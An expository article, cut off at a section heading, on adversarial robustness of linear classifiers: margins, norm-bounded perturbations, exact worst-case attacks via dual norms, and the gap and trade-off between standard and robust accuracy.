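# Adversarial Robustness of Linear Classifiers and the Gap Between Robust and Standard Accuracy

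## Linear classifiers, white-box attackers and two kinds of accuracy

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by multiplying each feature by a fixed weight, adding the results and checking whether the total falls above or below a threshold. Linear classifiers are quick to run and do well on problems with many features, such as sorting documents by the words in them. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to still classify inputs correctly when someone alters them slightly to cause an error. Accuracy on ordinary inputs does not measure this. For example, a filter that catches nearly all spam may catch almost none of it once spammers add a few well-chosen words. Linear classifiers are useful for studying robustness because researchers can compute the most damaging small change exactly, whereas for a deep neural network they can usually only search for it.

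### The classifier and its margin

An input is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), called features. In a spam filter, each feature might be 1 if a certain word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. In an image, each might be the brightness of one pixel. A linear classifier has a weight for each feature, which together form the vector w, and a number b called the bias. It computes the score w·x + b, where w·x is w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and predicts its sign, +1 or −1. The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score is exactly zero. This boundary is a line with two features, a plane with three, and a hyperplane, the flat equivalent in higher dimensions, with more.

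The margin of an input x with true label y (+1 or −1) is y(w·x + b). It is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong. Take w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and x = (1, 0.5). The score w·x + b is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the margin is 1 if the true label is +1 and −1 if it is −1. Doubling w and b doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so the margin alone does not measure distance. The distance from the input to the boundary is the absolute value of the margin divided by the length of w.

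Logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM) are two common ways of choosing w and b from labelled training examples. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability that the label is +1, 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), and picks the weights that minimise the average of log(1 + e^−margin) over the training set. This loss shrinks as margins grow but never reaches zero. The linear SVM uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which is zero once the margin reaches 1, and adds a penalty on the squared length of w. If some hyperplane separates the two classes in the training data, the strict form of the SVM picks the one farthest from the nearest training example. Both methods produce a w and a b, which are all that someone needs to attack the finished classifier.

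### How large a change the attacker may make

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input at test time, so the classifier receives x + δ instead of x. A budget ε limits the size of δ, because otherwise the attacker could replace the input altogether. There are several ways to measure this size. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the features, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the l∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one feature. For δ = (0.3, −0.4), these are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4.

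With two features, the region the attacker can reach from x under the l2 norm is a disc of radius ε centred on x. Under l∞ it is a square with sides of length 2ε parallel to the axes, because each feature can change by up to ε independently. Under l1 it is a smaller square standing on one corner, because the sizes of the two changes can add up to at most ε. An l∞ attacker on an image can brighten or darken every pixel a little. An l1 attacker can concentrate the whole change in a few pixels or, in a spam filter with 0-or-1 features, add or remove a limited number of words.

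Limiting an attacker by a norm is a simplification that makes exact answers possible. Real attackers rarely face a limit of exactly this form. Someone hiding malicious code in a PDF file, for instance, can easily add objects to the file but can hardly remove any without corrupting it.

### What the attacker knows, and where the subject began

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. For a linear classifier, knowing w and b is enough. A grey-box attacker knows the features and perhaps the type of model, and has to train a substitute on similar data. A black-box attacker mostly sends queries and observes the outputs. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but assuming it gives the worst case, and a defence that survives the worst case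 does not depend on secrecy. Early experiments also suggest that secrecy gave less protection than one might hope.

Those experiments began with spam, about a decade before the better-known work on neural networks. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, attacked a naive Bayes filter, which is linear because it adds up one weight per word. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in one collection. When an attacker with complete information could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. A second filter, built on the assumption that the attacker would use exactly this strategy, missed only 93, but a spammer who knew about the new filter would have had no reason to keep using the old strategy. In Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005), the attacker no longer had complete information and could only send test messages and see which ones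 the filter blocked. In 16% to 28% of runs, the search never found a usable starting point. In more than half of the other runs, the attacker found a way to get spam past the filter with at most 17% more word changes than the minimum. This typically took between about 9,000 and 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the word list.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, extended evasion to nonlinear models by following the gradient of the score, the direction in which it changes fastest, within a distance budget. They attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, and adding 5 to 10 keywords got a file past a linear SVM almost every time. An attacker who had to train a substitute classifier on just 100 files did only slightly worse. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched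 for the smallest l2 change that would make an image classifier err, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried on every network. They named the results adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same problem, though many readers took it for a defect of deep networks in particular. Szegedy and colleagues had already included linear models in their measurements on handwritten digits. The average change per pixel needed to bring accuracy to zero, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, was 0.062 for the least regularised linear classifier, and 0.058 and 0.065 for two small neural networks.

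### Standard, perturbed and robust accuracy

Standard accuracy, also called clean accuracy, is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every perturbation within the budget. An input counts as a failure if any permitted δ causes an error, even if no attacker would have found it. Experiments measure perturbed accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after a particular attack has altered them. An attack tries only some of the permitted perturbations, so perturbed accuracy is never lower than robust accuracy and can be far higher if the attack is weak.

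Spam experiments show how much a filter's measured robustness depends on how the attacker chooses words. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion paper by Lowd and Meek, describes an attacker who pads spam with words typical of legitimate mail. Adding random dictionary words made the messages look more like spam, so a tester who tried only those would have called the filters safe. When the attacker picked words by comparing public collections of text, adding 112 words got half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter, and adding 149 did the same for a maximum entropy filter (another name for logistic regression). When the attacker used test queries to find the best words, the same two filters required only 29 and 9 words, respectively.

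Random noise is an equally poor test for images. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, which made them hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations about one sixteenth of that size, computed for that classifier, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

In the PDF experiments, the neural networks seemed much harder to evade than the SVMs, but Biggio and colleagues traced this to a weakness in their attack. Far from the boundary, the networks' score was almost flat, so the gradient was too small to guide the search. Once they added a term that pulled the altered files towards legitimate ones, evasion succeeded far more often. Accuracy under the standard gradient attacks on neural networks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), is likewise a perturbed accuracy, and the robust accuracy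 may be lower.

### Splitting the robust error

Errors are easier to add up than accuracies. The standard error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and the robust error is the share that some perturbation within the budget makes it get wrong. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write the second in terms of the first:

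robust error = standard error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that some permitted δ can move to or across the decision boundary. If a permitted δ leads to a mistake, either the classifier was already wrong at δ = 0, or it was right and a nonzero δ moved the input to or across the boundary. No input can belong to both groups, so the robust error is the sum of the standard error and the boundary error.

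For example, a classifier with one feature x might predict +1 when x is above 0 and −1 when it is below, so that w = 1 and b = 0. Suppose five inputs with true label +1 lie at 3, 2, 1.5, 0.4 and −0.8, and five with true label −1 lie at −3, −2.5, −1.2, −0.6 and −0.3. The classifier errs only on the positive input at −0.8, so its standard error is 10% and its standard accuracy is 90%. An attacker with a budget of ε = 0.5 can push only two of the correctly classified inputs, those at 0.4 and −0.3, across the boundary. The boundary error is therefore 20%, the robust error is 30% and the robust accuracy is 70%. A weaker attacker who adds 0.5 to every input would fool the classifier at −0.3 but not at 0.4, and would measure a perturbed accuracy of 80%.

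### The gap and the trade-off

The gap is a classifier's standard accuracy minus its robust accuracy. It equals the boundary error in the split above, so it is never negative. It is zero only if practically no correctly classified input is close enough to the boundary for the attacker to move it across. In the example, the gap is 20 percentage points.

A trade-off is a statement about many classifiers at once. It exists when no classifier attains both the best possible standard accuracy and the best possible robust accuracy, so that whoever wants the most of one has to give up some of the other. A gap does not imply a trade-off, and the same ten points show why. Suppose we may move the threshold:

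| Threshold | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.45 | 80% | 80% | 70% |

No threshold gets more than nine of the ten points right, and at ε = 0.5 none has a robust accuracy above 80%. A threshold of 0.3 achieves both. It still has a gap of 10 points, but there is no trade-off, and the original threshold of 0 was merely a poor choice. At ε = 1 the situation changes. The best robust accuracy is now 70%, and only thresholds above 0.4 reach it. They misclassify the positive input at 0.4, so standard accuracy falls to 80%. The data are the same and only the budget has grown, yet now one has to choose. (The comparison covers linear rules only. A rule with several thresholds could get all ten points right, so whether there is a trade-off also depends on which classifiers are allowed to compete.)

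At the same rate of false alarms, Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter, but it was easier to fool once the attacker could send queries, because it put very large weights on some words. Choosing between these two filters therefore means trading accuracy against robustness. The comparison doesn't rule out a third filter that is more accurate and harder to fool than both.

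Proving a trade-off requires an argument about every possible rule, and Zhang and colleagues give a small example. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in stripes of width ε whose labels alternate. A rule that follows the stripes has no standard error, but every input lies within ε of a stripe with the opposite label, so its robust error is 100%. A rule that assigns +1 to every input is wrong half the time, with or without perturbations, so its robust error is 50%, the lowest any rule can attain. The example is contrived because the perturbations that defeat the stripe rule move inputs to places where the true label is different.

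With more natural data, there may or may not be a trade-off between standard and robust accuracy. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) studies two classes with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions and an attacker limited in the l2 norm. If the classes are equally common, the rule with the lowest standard error also has the lowest robust error, so there is a gap between the two accuracies but no trade-off. If one class is more common, no rule minimises both errors, even with unlimited training data and computing power.

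## The worst perturbation of a linear classifier, computed exactly

For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives the most damaging perturbation within a budget, the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and the robust accuracy. Nobody has to search through the infinitely many perturbations that the budget allows.

### How much margin the attacker can remove

When the attacker adds δ to x, the margin becomes

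y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y w·δ

The first term on the right is the original margin, which the attacker cannot change. The second contains only the label, the weights and the perturbation. The attacker wants to make it as negative as the budget allows, and this minimum does not depend on x or b.

The product w·δ is the sum w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d. Under an l∞ budget, each δᵢ lies between −ε and ε, so each term is at most ε|wᵢ| in size and the sum is at most ε times the l1 norm of w. Under an l1 budget, the attacker can distribute a total change of at most ε over the features. One unit of change to feature i moves the score by |wᵢ|, so ε units can move it by at most ε times the largest |wᵢ|, which is the l∞ norm of w. Under an l2 budget, w·δ equals the l2 norm of w times the l2 norm of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is at most ε times the l2 norm of w.

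Hölder's inequality covers all three cases. For any p and q with 1/p + 1/q = 1, the size of w·δ is at most the lp norm of δ times the lq norm of w. (The lp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the |δᵢ|^p, and the l∞ norm is its limit as p grows.) The norm that applies to w is the dual of the attacker's norm. In general, the dual norm ‖w‖* is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of norm at most 1, a definition that works for any norm. A budget of ε multiplies this value by ε. Dohmatob (2024), in *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, uses it to derive the worst case for an arbitrary norm:

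worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖*

### The perturbation that reaches the limit

For each of the three norms, a simple perturbation removes exactly this much margin:

- **l∞:** δ = −yε sign(w). Every feature changes by the full ε, in whichever direction hurts.
- **l2:** δ = −yε w/‖w‖₂. Each feature changes in proportion to its weight, so the input moves perpendicular to the decision boundary.
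- **l1:** δ is zero except in the feature j with the largest absolute weight, where it is −yε sign(wⱼ). The whole budget goes to one feature.

Substituting the first perturbation into y w·δ gives −ε times the sum of wᵢ sign(wᵢ), which is −ε‖w‖₁, and the other two follow the same way. For other values of p, the size of the change to feature i is proportional to |wᵢ|^(q−1), as in a formula that *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits to Melachrinoudis (1997). At q = 1 all the changes are the same size, at q = 2 they are proportional to |wᵢ|, and as q grows the perturbation concentrates on the feature with the largest |wᵢ|.

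Since x does not appear in any of these formulas, the attacker can add the same perturbation to every input of a class. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tests this on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the l∞ perturbation raised the error rate to 99%. The pattern consists of the signs of the weights, and a person would not easily connect it with either digit. The effect is so large partly because the l1 norm of w adds up contributions from hundreds of pixels.

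### The smallest perturbation that flips a prediction

Often it is more useful to know how large a budget the attacker needs. Setting the worst-case margin to zero and solving for ε gives the flipping distance of a correctly classified input:

flipping distance = y(w·x + b) / ‖w‖*

The worst-case margin stays positive for any smaller budget, but at exactly this budget the perturbation above puts the input on the decision boundary, which counts as an error here. Any larger budget lets the attacker cross the boundary. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) describes the same quantity geometrically, as the radius at which a ball growing around x first touches the boundary. The ball is a hypercube for an l∞ attacker. For l2 it is an ordinary ball, and the flipping distance is the perpendicular distance to the boundary.

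Suppose a linear classifier has w = (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and b = 0, and the input x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1) has true label +1. The score is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.05 = 1.15, which is also the margin because the label is +1.

| Attacker's norm | Dual norm of w | Flipping distance | Perturbation that brings the score to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4 | 1.15 / 4 = 0.2875 | (−0.2875, 0.2875, −0.2875, 0.2875) |
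| l2 | √5.5 ≈ 2.345 | 1.15 / 2.345 ≈ 0.490 | (−0.418, 0.209, −0.105, 0.105) |
| l1 | 2 | 1.15 / 2 = 0.575 | (−0.575, 0, 0, 0) |

An l∞ attacker with ε = 0.3 has slightly more budget than it needs to flip the prediction. The perturbed input is (0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4), and its score is 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.05, so the prediction becomes −1. Of the 16 ways to move every feature up or down by exactly 0.3, only this one works, and the next best leaves a score of 0.25. Someone who tried a handful of random sign patterns would probably conclude that the input was safe.

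The same ε = 0.3 leaves a margin of about 0.45 under l2 and 0.55 under l1. Budgets in different norms are not numerically comparable, because a budget of 0.3 allows much less change under l1 than under l∞. The larger l1 margin therefore does not make the classifier safer against l1 attackers in practice.

### Robust accuracy from one pass over the data

A linear classifier labels an input correctly under every permitted perturbation exactly when the input's worst-case margin is positive. Robust accuracy is therefore the share of inputs whose margin exceeds ε‖w‖*. Computing it requires the dual norm of w and one pass over the data to find the margins, which standard accuracy requires anyway. Because the attack is exact, accuracy under it equals robust accuracy, and no other permitted attack can lower it further.

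In the ten-input example from the previous section, the only weight is 1, so the dual norm is 1 and robust accuracy is the share of margins above ε. Once the margins are sorted, computing robust accuracy at any budget only requires counting. Measuring perturbations in a different norm changes only the dual norm, not the margins.

The gap between standard and robust accuracy is the share of inputs with a margin above 0 but no higher than ε‖w‖*. A classifier can have a small gap because its margins are large or because its weights have a small dual norm, but only the ratio of margin to dual norm matters, since doubling w and b doubles both.

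If a hyperplane separates the two classes in a data set, the most robust linear classifier is the one that withstands the largest budget without an error. The largest budget a classifier withstands is its smallest flipping distance in the set, which equals 1/‖w‖* when w and b are rescaled so that the smallest margin is 1. The most robust classifier therefore has the smallest dual norm among all those whose margins are at least 1. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) revisits this result from robust optimisation. For an l2 attacker, this classifier is the hard-margin SVM. For an l∞ attacker, it is the classifier with the smallest l1 norm, which generally has different weights.

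### Several classes

A linear classifier for K classes has a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose it correctly predicts class c. An attacker succeeds as soon as any rival class k catches up, that is, when the difference between the scores of c and k falls to zero. This difference is itself a linear function of the input, with weights w_c − w_k and bias b_c − b_k, so the two-class formula applies to it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, compute one distance per rival and take the smallest:

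flipping distance = smallest over k of (score of c − score of k) / ‖w_c − w_k‖*

The inputs that receive label c form a region with flat sides, one for each neighboring class, and the attacker aims for the nearest side. The class with the second-highest score is not always the nearest. If the runner-up trails by 1 and its weight difference from c has a dual norm of 2, its distance is 1/2 = 0.5. A third class that trails by 2 is closer if its weight difference has a dual norm of 5, because its distance is 2/5 = 0.4.

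Exact robust accuracy thus takes K − 1 comparisons per input instead of one. The attacker can apply only one of the K − 1 perturbations, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* points out that a single perturbation usually cannot line up with the weights of every class. Adding up the damage that each class's weights would allow therefore overstates the threat. An attack that follows the gradient of the usual training loss can understate it. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi et al., 2018) shows that this gradient mixes the weights of all the rival classes according to their current probabilities, so the attack may not take the shortest route to any of them. With two classes there is only one rival, so this problem does not arise.

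### Features with a limited range

The formulas so far omit the limits on pixel brightness, which must stay between 0 and 1. The limits make no difference in the four-feature example because all the perturbed inputs stay within them, but they matter if we raise the bias from 0 to 0.1. The score is then 1.25, and an l1 attacker without range limits would lower the first feature by 0.625. But that feature starts at 0.6 and can fall only to 0, which removes 1.2 from the score. To remove the remaining 0.05, the attacker has to raise the second feature, which has the next-largest weight, by 0.05. This increases the flipping distance from 0.625 to 0.65.

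A common shortcut is to compute the unrestricted perturbation and clip any feature value that falls outside the range. In this example, clipping would leave the score at 0.05 and the prediction unchanged, even though a slightly larger perturbation within the range would change it. Under l∞ with a fixed budget, clipping gives the exact worst case because the budget and the range both limit each feature separately. Under l1 and l2, clipping leaves unused some of the budget that the attacker could apply to other features.

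*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) replaces clipping with exact procedures for finding the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class under the l1, l2, and l∞ norms. For l1, the attacker moves features to the ends of their ranges one at a time, starting with the largest weight, and moves the last feature only as far as needed to bring the score to zero. For l2, all features move at once, at speeds proportional to their weights, and each stops at its limit while the others continue. The l∞ procedure is the same except that all features move at equal speed. No closed formula covers these cases, but the slowest step is sorting the d features, which takes time proportional to d log d.

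With a fixed l1 budget ε, the attacker follows the same order and stops when the budget runs out. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, calculate that this changes more than 2ε features on average over the usual range of budgets, if the starting values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They use ε = 12 for small colour images with 3,072 brightness values, so the exact attack would change more than 24 values on average. The unrestricted formula would change a single value by 12, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1.

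The procedure also works for spam filters. If every feature is 0 or 1 and the budget is a whole number of words, it adds or removes the words that lower the margin most, and the features stay 0 or 1. The limits may also differ between features and between inputs. If an attacker can add objects to a PDF file but not remove them, each feature's lower limit is its current value. Some files may then be impossible to disguise at any budget, because the score keeps its sign even when every feature has moved as far as allowed in the direction that lowers the margin.

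With many classes, one rarely needs to solve the range-limited problem for every rival. A range limit cannot reduce a distance, so one can sort the rivals by their unrestricted distances, solve the range-limited problems in that order, and stop once the smallest range-limited distance found is less than the next unrestricted distance. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) uses this method for neural networks, where taking the range into account improved the guaranteed distances by 20% on average.

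### Linear regression

A linear regression model outputs the number w·x + b instead of its sign. Lecture notes from MIT show that an l∞ attacker can raise this output by ε‖w‖₁, and for other norms the shift is ε‖w‖*. The attacker can also lower the output by the same amount, and will choose whichever direction increases the error. The worst-case absolute error is therefore the original absolute error plus ε‖w‖*.

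If the four-feature model were a regression model and the true value were 1, its output of 1.15 would be too high by 0.15. An l∞ attacker with ε = 0.3 can shift the output by 1.2 in either direction. Shifting it down would give an error of 1.05, and shifting it up would give 1.35. Unlike in classification, the attacker has to know whether the output is too high or too low, so the same perturbation is not the worst one for every input.

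### Where the exact answer ends

All of these results depend on the score being a linear function of the features that the attacker changes. They still hold if the classifier first applies a linear preprocessing step, such as rescaling the features or averaging neighbouring pixels. If that step multiplies the input by a matrix A, the combined system is a linear classifier with weights Aᵀw, and the attacker uses those weights to compute the perturbation.

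The formula can fail when the classifier includes a nonlinear step. Suppose the four-feature classifier first rounds every feature to 0 or 1. The input becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), with a score of 2. An l∞ attacker with ε = 0.05 cannot change the score, though the formula predicts a drop of 0.2. With ε = 0.11, the attacker can lower the first feature to 0.49, which rounds to 0, and the score drops by 2 instead of the predicted 0.44.

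Gopalakrishnan and colleagues study a more useful nonlinear step, meant as a defence. It writes the input as a sum of fixed patterns (an orthonormal basis), keeps the K patterns with the largest coefficients and discards the rest. As long as the perturbation does not change which patterns are kept, the step acts on it as a linear projection. The best l∞ attack then follows the signs of the projected weights rather than those of w, and it differs between inputs because each input keeps its own patterns. For inputs that consist of only K patterns, the selection is certain to stay the same if the smallest kept coefficient is more than 2ε times the largest l1 norm of any pattern. Otherwise the attacker may be able to change the selection, in which case the formula no longer gives the worst case.

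They tested the defence on a linear SVM that distinguishes pairs of handwritten digits. Without the defence, the exact attack with ε = 0.1 cut accuracy to 0.25%, which is the SVM's robust accuracy at that ε. With the defence keeping 2% of the coefficients, accuracy was 98.37% against an attacker who knew only w, and 95.37% against one who also knew about the defence. The 98.37% comes from an attack aimed at the wrong weights. The 95.37% comes from a fairer test, but it equals robust accuracy only if no permitted perturbation would have harmfully changed which coefficients were kept.

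Many neural networks divide the input space into regions and apply a different linear function in each. Within one region, the calculation in this section is still exact. Solving it in every region and taking the smallest result would give the exact flipping distance for the whole network, but *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) notes that there are far too many regions for this to be practical. Croce and Hein (2019) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

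The distance can still be bounded from both sides. The size of any successful attack is an upper bound. For a lower bound, Hein and Andriushchenko divide the predicted class's lead over each rival by the largest dual norm of that lead's gradient within a ball around x. No perturbation smaller than both the lowest of these ratios and the ball's radius can change the prediction. In a linear classifier the gradient is w_c − w_k everywhere, so with a large enough ball the lower bound equals the flipping distance. In a network, the more the gradient varies within the ball, the further the lower bound can fall below the true distance.

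## Why small changes add up in high dimensions

A linear classifier's score is a sum of one contribution per feature. An image has hundreds or thousands of features, so changes too small to notice in any single pixel can add up to a large change in the score. In 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* offered this as the main reason why both linear classifiers and deep networks are easy to fool. Small changes do add up this way, but the unaltered image's score is also a sum over all the features, so having many features does not by itself make a classifier vulnerable.

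### A small change to every feature

An l∞ attacker can shift the score by ε‖w‖₁. If the d weights have an average absolute value of m, then ‖w‖₁ = md and the shift is εmd (εmn in the paper, which writes n for the number of features). The shift grows in proportion to the number of features, even though the limit on each feature stays at ε. Digital images usually store brightness in 256 steps, and a classifier should ignore changes of a single step. Changing every brightness value by one step can move the score by about 3m on a 28 × 28 greyscale image, and by about 590m on a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 brightness values.

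Andrej Karpathy's blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (2015) works through a case with ten features:

x = (2, −1, 3, −2, 2, 2, 1, −4, 5, 1)
w = (−1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1)

Suppose a logistic regression classifier has no bias and ten weights, each 1 or −1, and gives an input a score of −3, which means a 5% probability of class +1. Moving every feature by 0.5 in the direction of its weight's sign adds 10 × 0.5 = 5 to the score, raising it to 2 and the probability to 88%. With 10,000 weights of this size, a change of 0.0005 per feature would also add 5.

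Besides the logistic regression model for 3s and 7s, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attacked a softmax classifier, which extends logistic regression to several classes, trained on all ten digits of MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 images of handwriting. The same ε of 0.25 raised its error rate to 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is easy to see, but the paper justifies this budget by arguing that MNIST pixels are almost all black or white and that people can still read the altered digits.

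Karpathy tried the attack on photographs. He shrank the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, to 64 × 64 pixels and trained a linear softmax classifier on each image's 12,288 brightness values. To make the classifier label a picture as a goldfish, he added a small multiple of the goldfish weights to the picture. This worked for almost any class he chose, often with no visible change. But his best classifier got only 3.0% of images right, so the experiment is better evidence that small changes can easily move the score than that they can easily fool an accurate classifier.

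### Random noise mostly cancels out

For a given l2 length, a perturbation's effect on the score is proportional to cos θ, where θ is the angle between the perturbation and w. The worst perturbation has cos θ = ±1, but for a random direction cos θ is usually close to zero. A direction can be written as a unit vector with d coordinates, and if one axis points along w, the coordinate on that axis is cos θ. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square is 1/d on average. The typical size of cos θ is therefore 1/√d, and the worst perturbation typically moves the score √d times as far as random noise of the same length. This factor is 28 for MNIST and about 111 for Karpathy's images.

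If each of the d features moves up or down by ε at random and all weights have size m, the score typically moves by about εm√d, because the sum of d random signs is typically about √d in size. The score moves by εmd if every feature's change pushes it in the same direction.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, made this comparison precise. They define ρ_adv as the average l2 distance from an input to the decision boundary, and ρ_rand as the average length that random perturbations can have before more than a share α of them change the prediction. For every linear classifier, and any α between 0 and 1/12,

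√d / √(2 ln(2/α)) ≤ ρ_rand / ρ_adv ≤ √d / √(1 − 12α)

At α = 1%, the ratio lies between 0.31√d and 1.07√d. When d is large, the random shift is nearly normally distributed and exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the ratio is about √d/2.33, or 0.43√d. Fawzi and colleagues measured both distances for a linear SVM that distinguished 4s from 5s with a test error of 7%. With every image scaled to length 1, ρ_adv was 0.08 and ρ_rand was 0.97. The ratio is about 12, which matches the estimate of 0.43√d for √d = 28.

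One example of the theorem uses square images that each contain one line of brightness 1 on a background of 0. The line is vertical in class +1 and horizontal in class −1. Every pixel also has a small amount a added to its brightness in vertical images and subtracted from it in horizontal ones. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels and compares the total with a threshold makes no errors, but it relies entirely on a. If the images are 50 × 50 and a is 0.002, an attacker can bring any image to the boundary by shifting every pixel by 0.002. Random noise has to be at least 15 times as long as this shift, measured as a vector, to change even 1% of predictions.

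No error-free linear classifier has a larger average distance to the boundary on these images. When the two classes are equally common, the bias cancels out of the average margin, which leaves w·(μ₊ − μ₋)/2, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means. Dividing by ‖w‖₂ shows that the average distance to the boundary is at most half the distance between the means. Each pixel lies on exactly one vertical and one horizontal line, so the lines contribute equally to both means, which differ only by 2a per pixel. Fawzi and colleagues therefore attribute the low robustness to the inflexibility of linear classifiers. For 2 × 2 images, they give a classifier that multiplies pairs of pixels and responds to the direction of the line. Its average distance to the boundary is 0.71 whatever the value of a, compared with 2a for the linear classifier.

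### How many inputs lie within reach

An average distance does not tell us what share of inputs an attacker can flip. Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, calculate this share for two equally common Gaussian classes with standard deviation σ in every direction. Let h be half the distance between the class means, and take the boundary that runs midway between them, perpendicular to the line joining them. An input's distance to the boundary, counted as negative if the classifier gets the input wrong, is then normally distributed with mean h and standard deviation σ. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, we get

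standard error = Φ(−h/σ)
robust error against an l2 attacker = Φ((ε − h)/σ)

The difference between the two is the boundary error. The number of features, d, appears in neither formula and matters only through the choice of ε. Shi and Ding argue that ε should grow with √d, because the natural noise in an input is about σ√d long and a perturbation much shorter than that is hard to notice. In the table, ε is 10% of the noise length and h is 3σ, so the standard error is 0.13% in every row.

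| Features | ε | Robust error | h needed for a robust error of 0.13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1σ | 2.3% | 4σ |
| 361 | 1.9σ | 13.6% | 4.9σ |
| 2,500 | 5σ | 97.7% | 8σ |
| 10,000 | 10σ | almost 100% | 13σ |

The separation between classes needed for good robust accuracy grows roughly with √d, while the separation needed for good standard accuracy doesn't depend on the dimension d. Shi and Ding checked the general version of these formulas by training linear SVMs on simulated data with 361 features. The measured error rates, averaged over 1,000 runs, closely matched those calculated from the formulas.

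The table is based on the assumption that extra features add noise but do not move the classes farther apart. Once ε exceeds h, the attacker can also move a typical input to a point where the other class is more likely, so its true label may have changed.

### The score grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the εmn argument leaves out the growth of w·x. The perturbation's effect, w·δ, grows in proportion to the number of features, but so does w·x if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so the ratio between them stays constant.

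They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of features by 51. They added a little noise to both versions and trained a linear SVM on each. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, an l2 attacker needed a perturbation of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, these are typical changes of 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel, so the extra pixels hardly helped the attacker.

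In a second test, the left half of each 100 × 100 image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The SVM ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. To reach the decision boundary, the attacker had to turn the whole right half grey, and a person would also place that grey image between the two classes. Small changes therefore cannot fool this classifier, even though it is linear and has 10,000 features.

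The flipping distance, which is the margin divided by the dual norm of w, explains both results. Under l∞, the margin is the sum of each feature's |wᵢ| times its offset, meaning how far the feature is from its value at a fixed point on the boundary, in the direction that favours the correct label. The dual norm is the sum of the |wᵢ|. The flipping distance is therefore a weighted average of the offsets, which does not grow or shrink merely because there are more features. In the half-image problem, every pixel with nonzero weight has an offset of 0.5, so the flipping distance is 0.5.

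The average is small when the leans are small or when they cancel. In Karpathy's ten-feature example, the features contribute 13 towards class −1 and 10 towards class +1, for a net lean of 3. Dividing that by 10 gives a flipping distance of 0.3, though the average feature size is 2.3. A classifier with many features can be accurate even when each one carries very little information. If the Gaussian classes with h = 3σ differ equally in all 10,000 features, each feature leans by only 0.03σ. One such feature is nearly useless, but together they give a standard error of 0.13%, because the noise in different features largely cancels. An attacker can cancel the average lean by shifting every feature by 0.03σ.

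### Weights where the data barely vary

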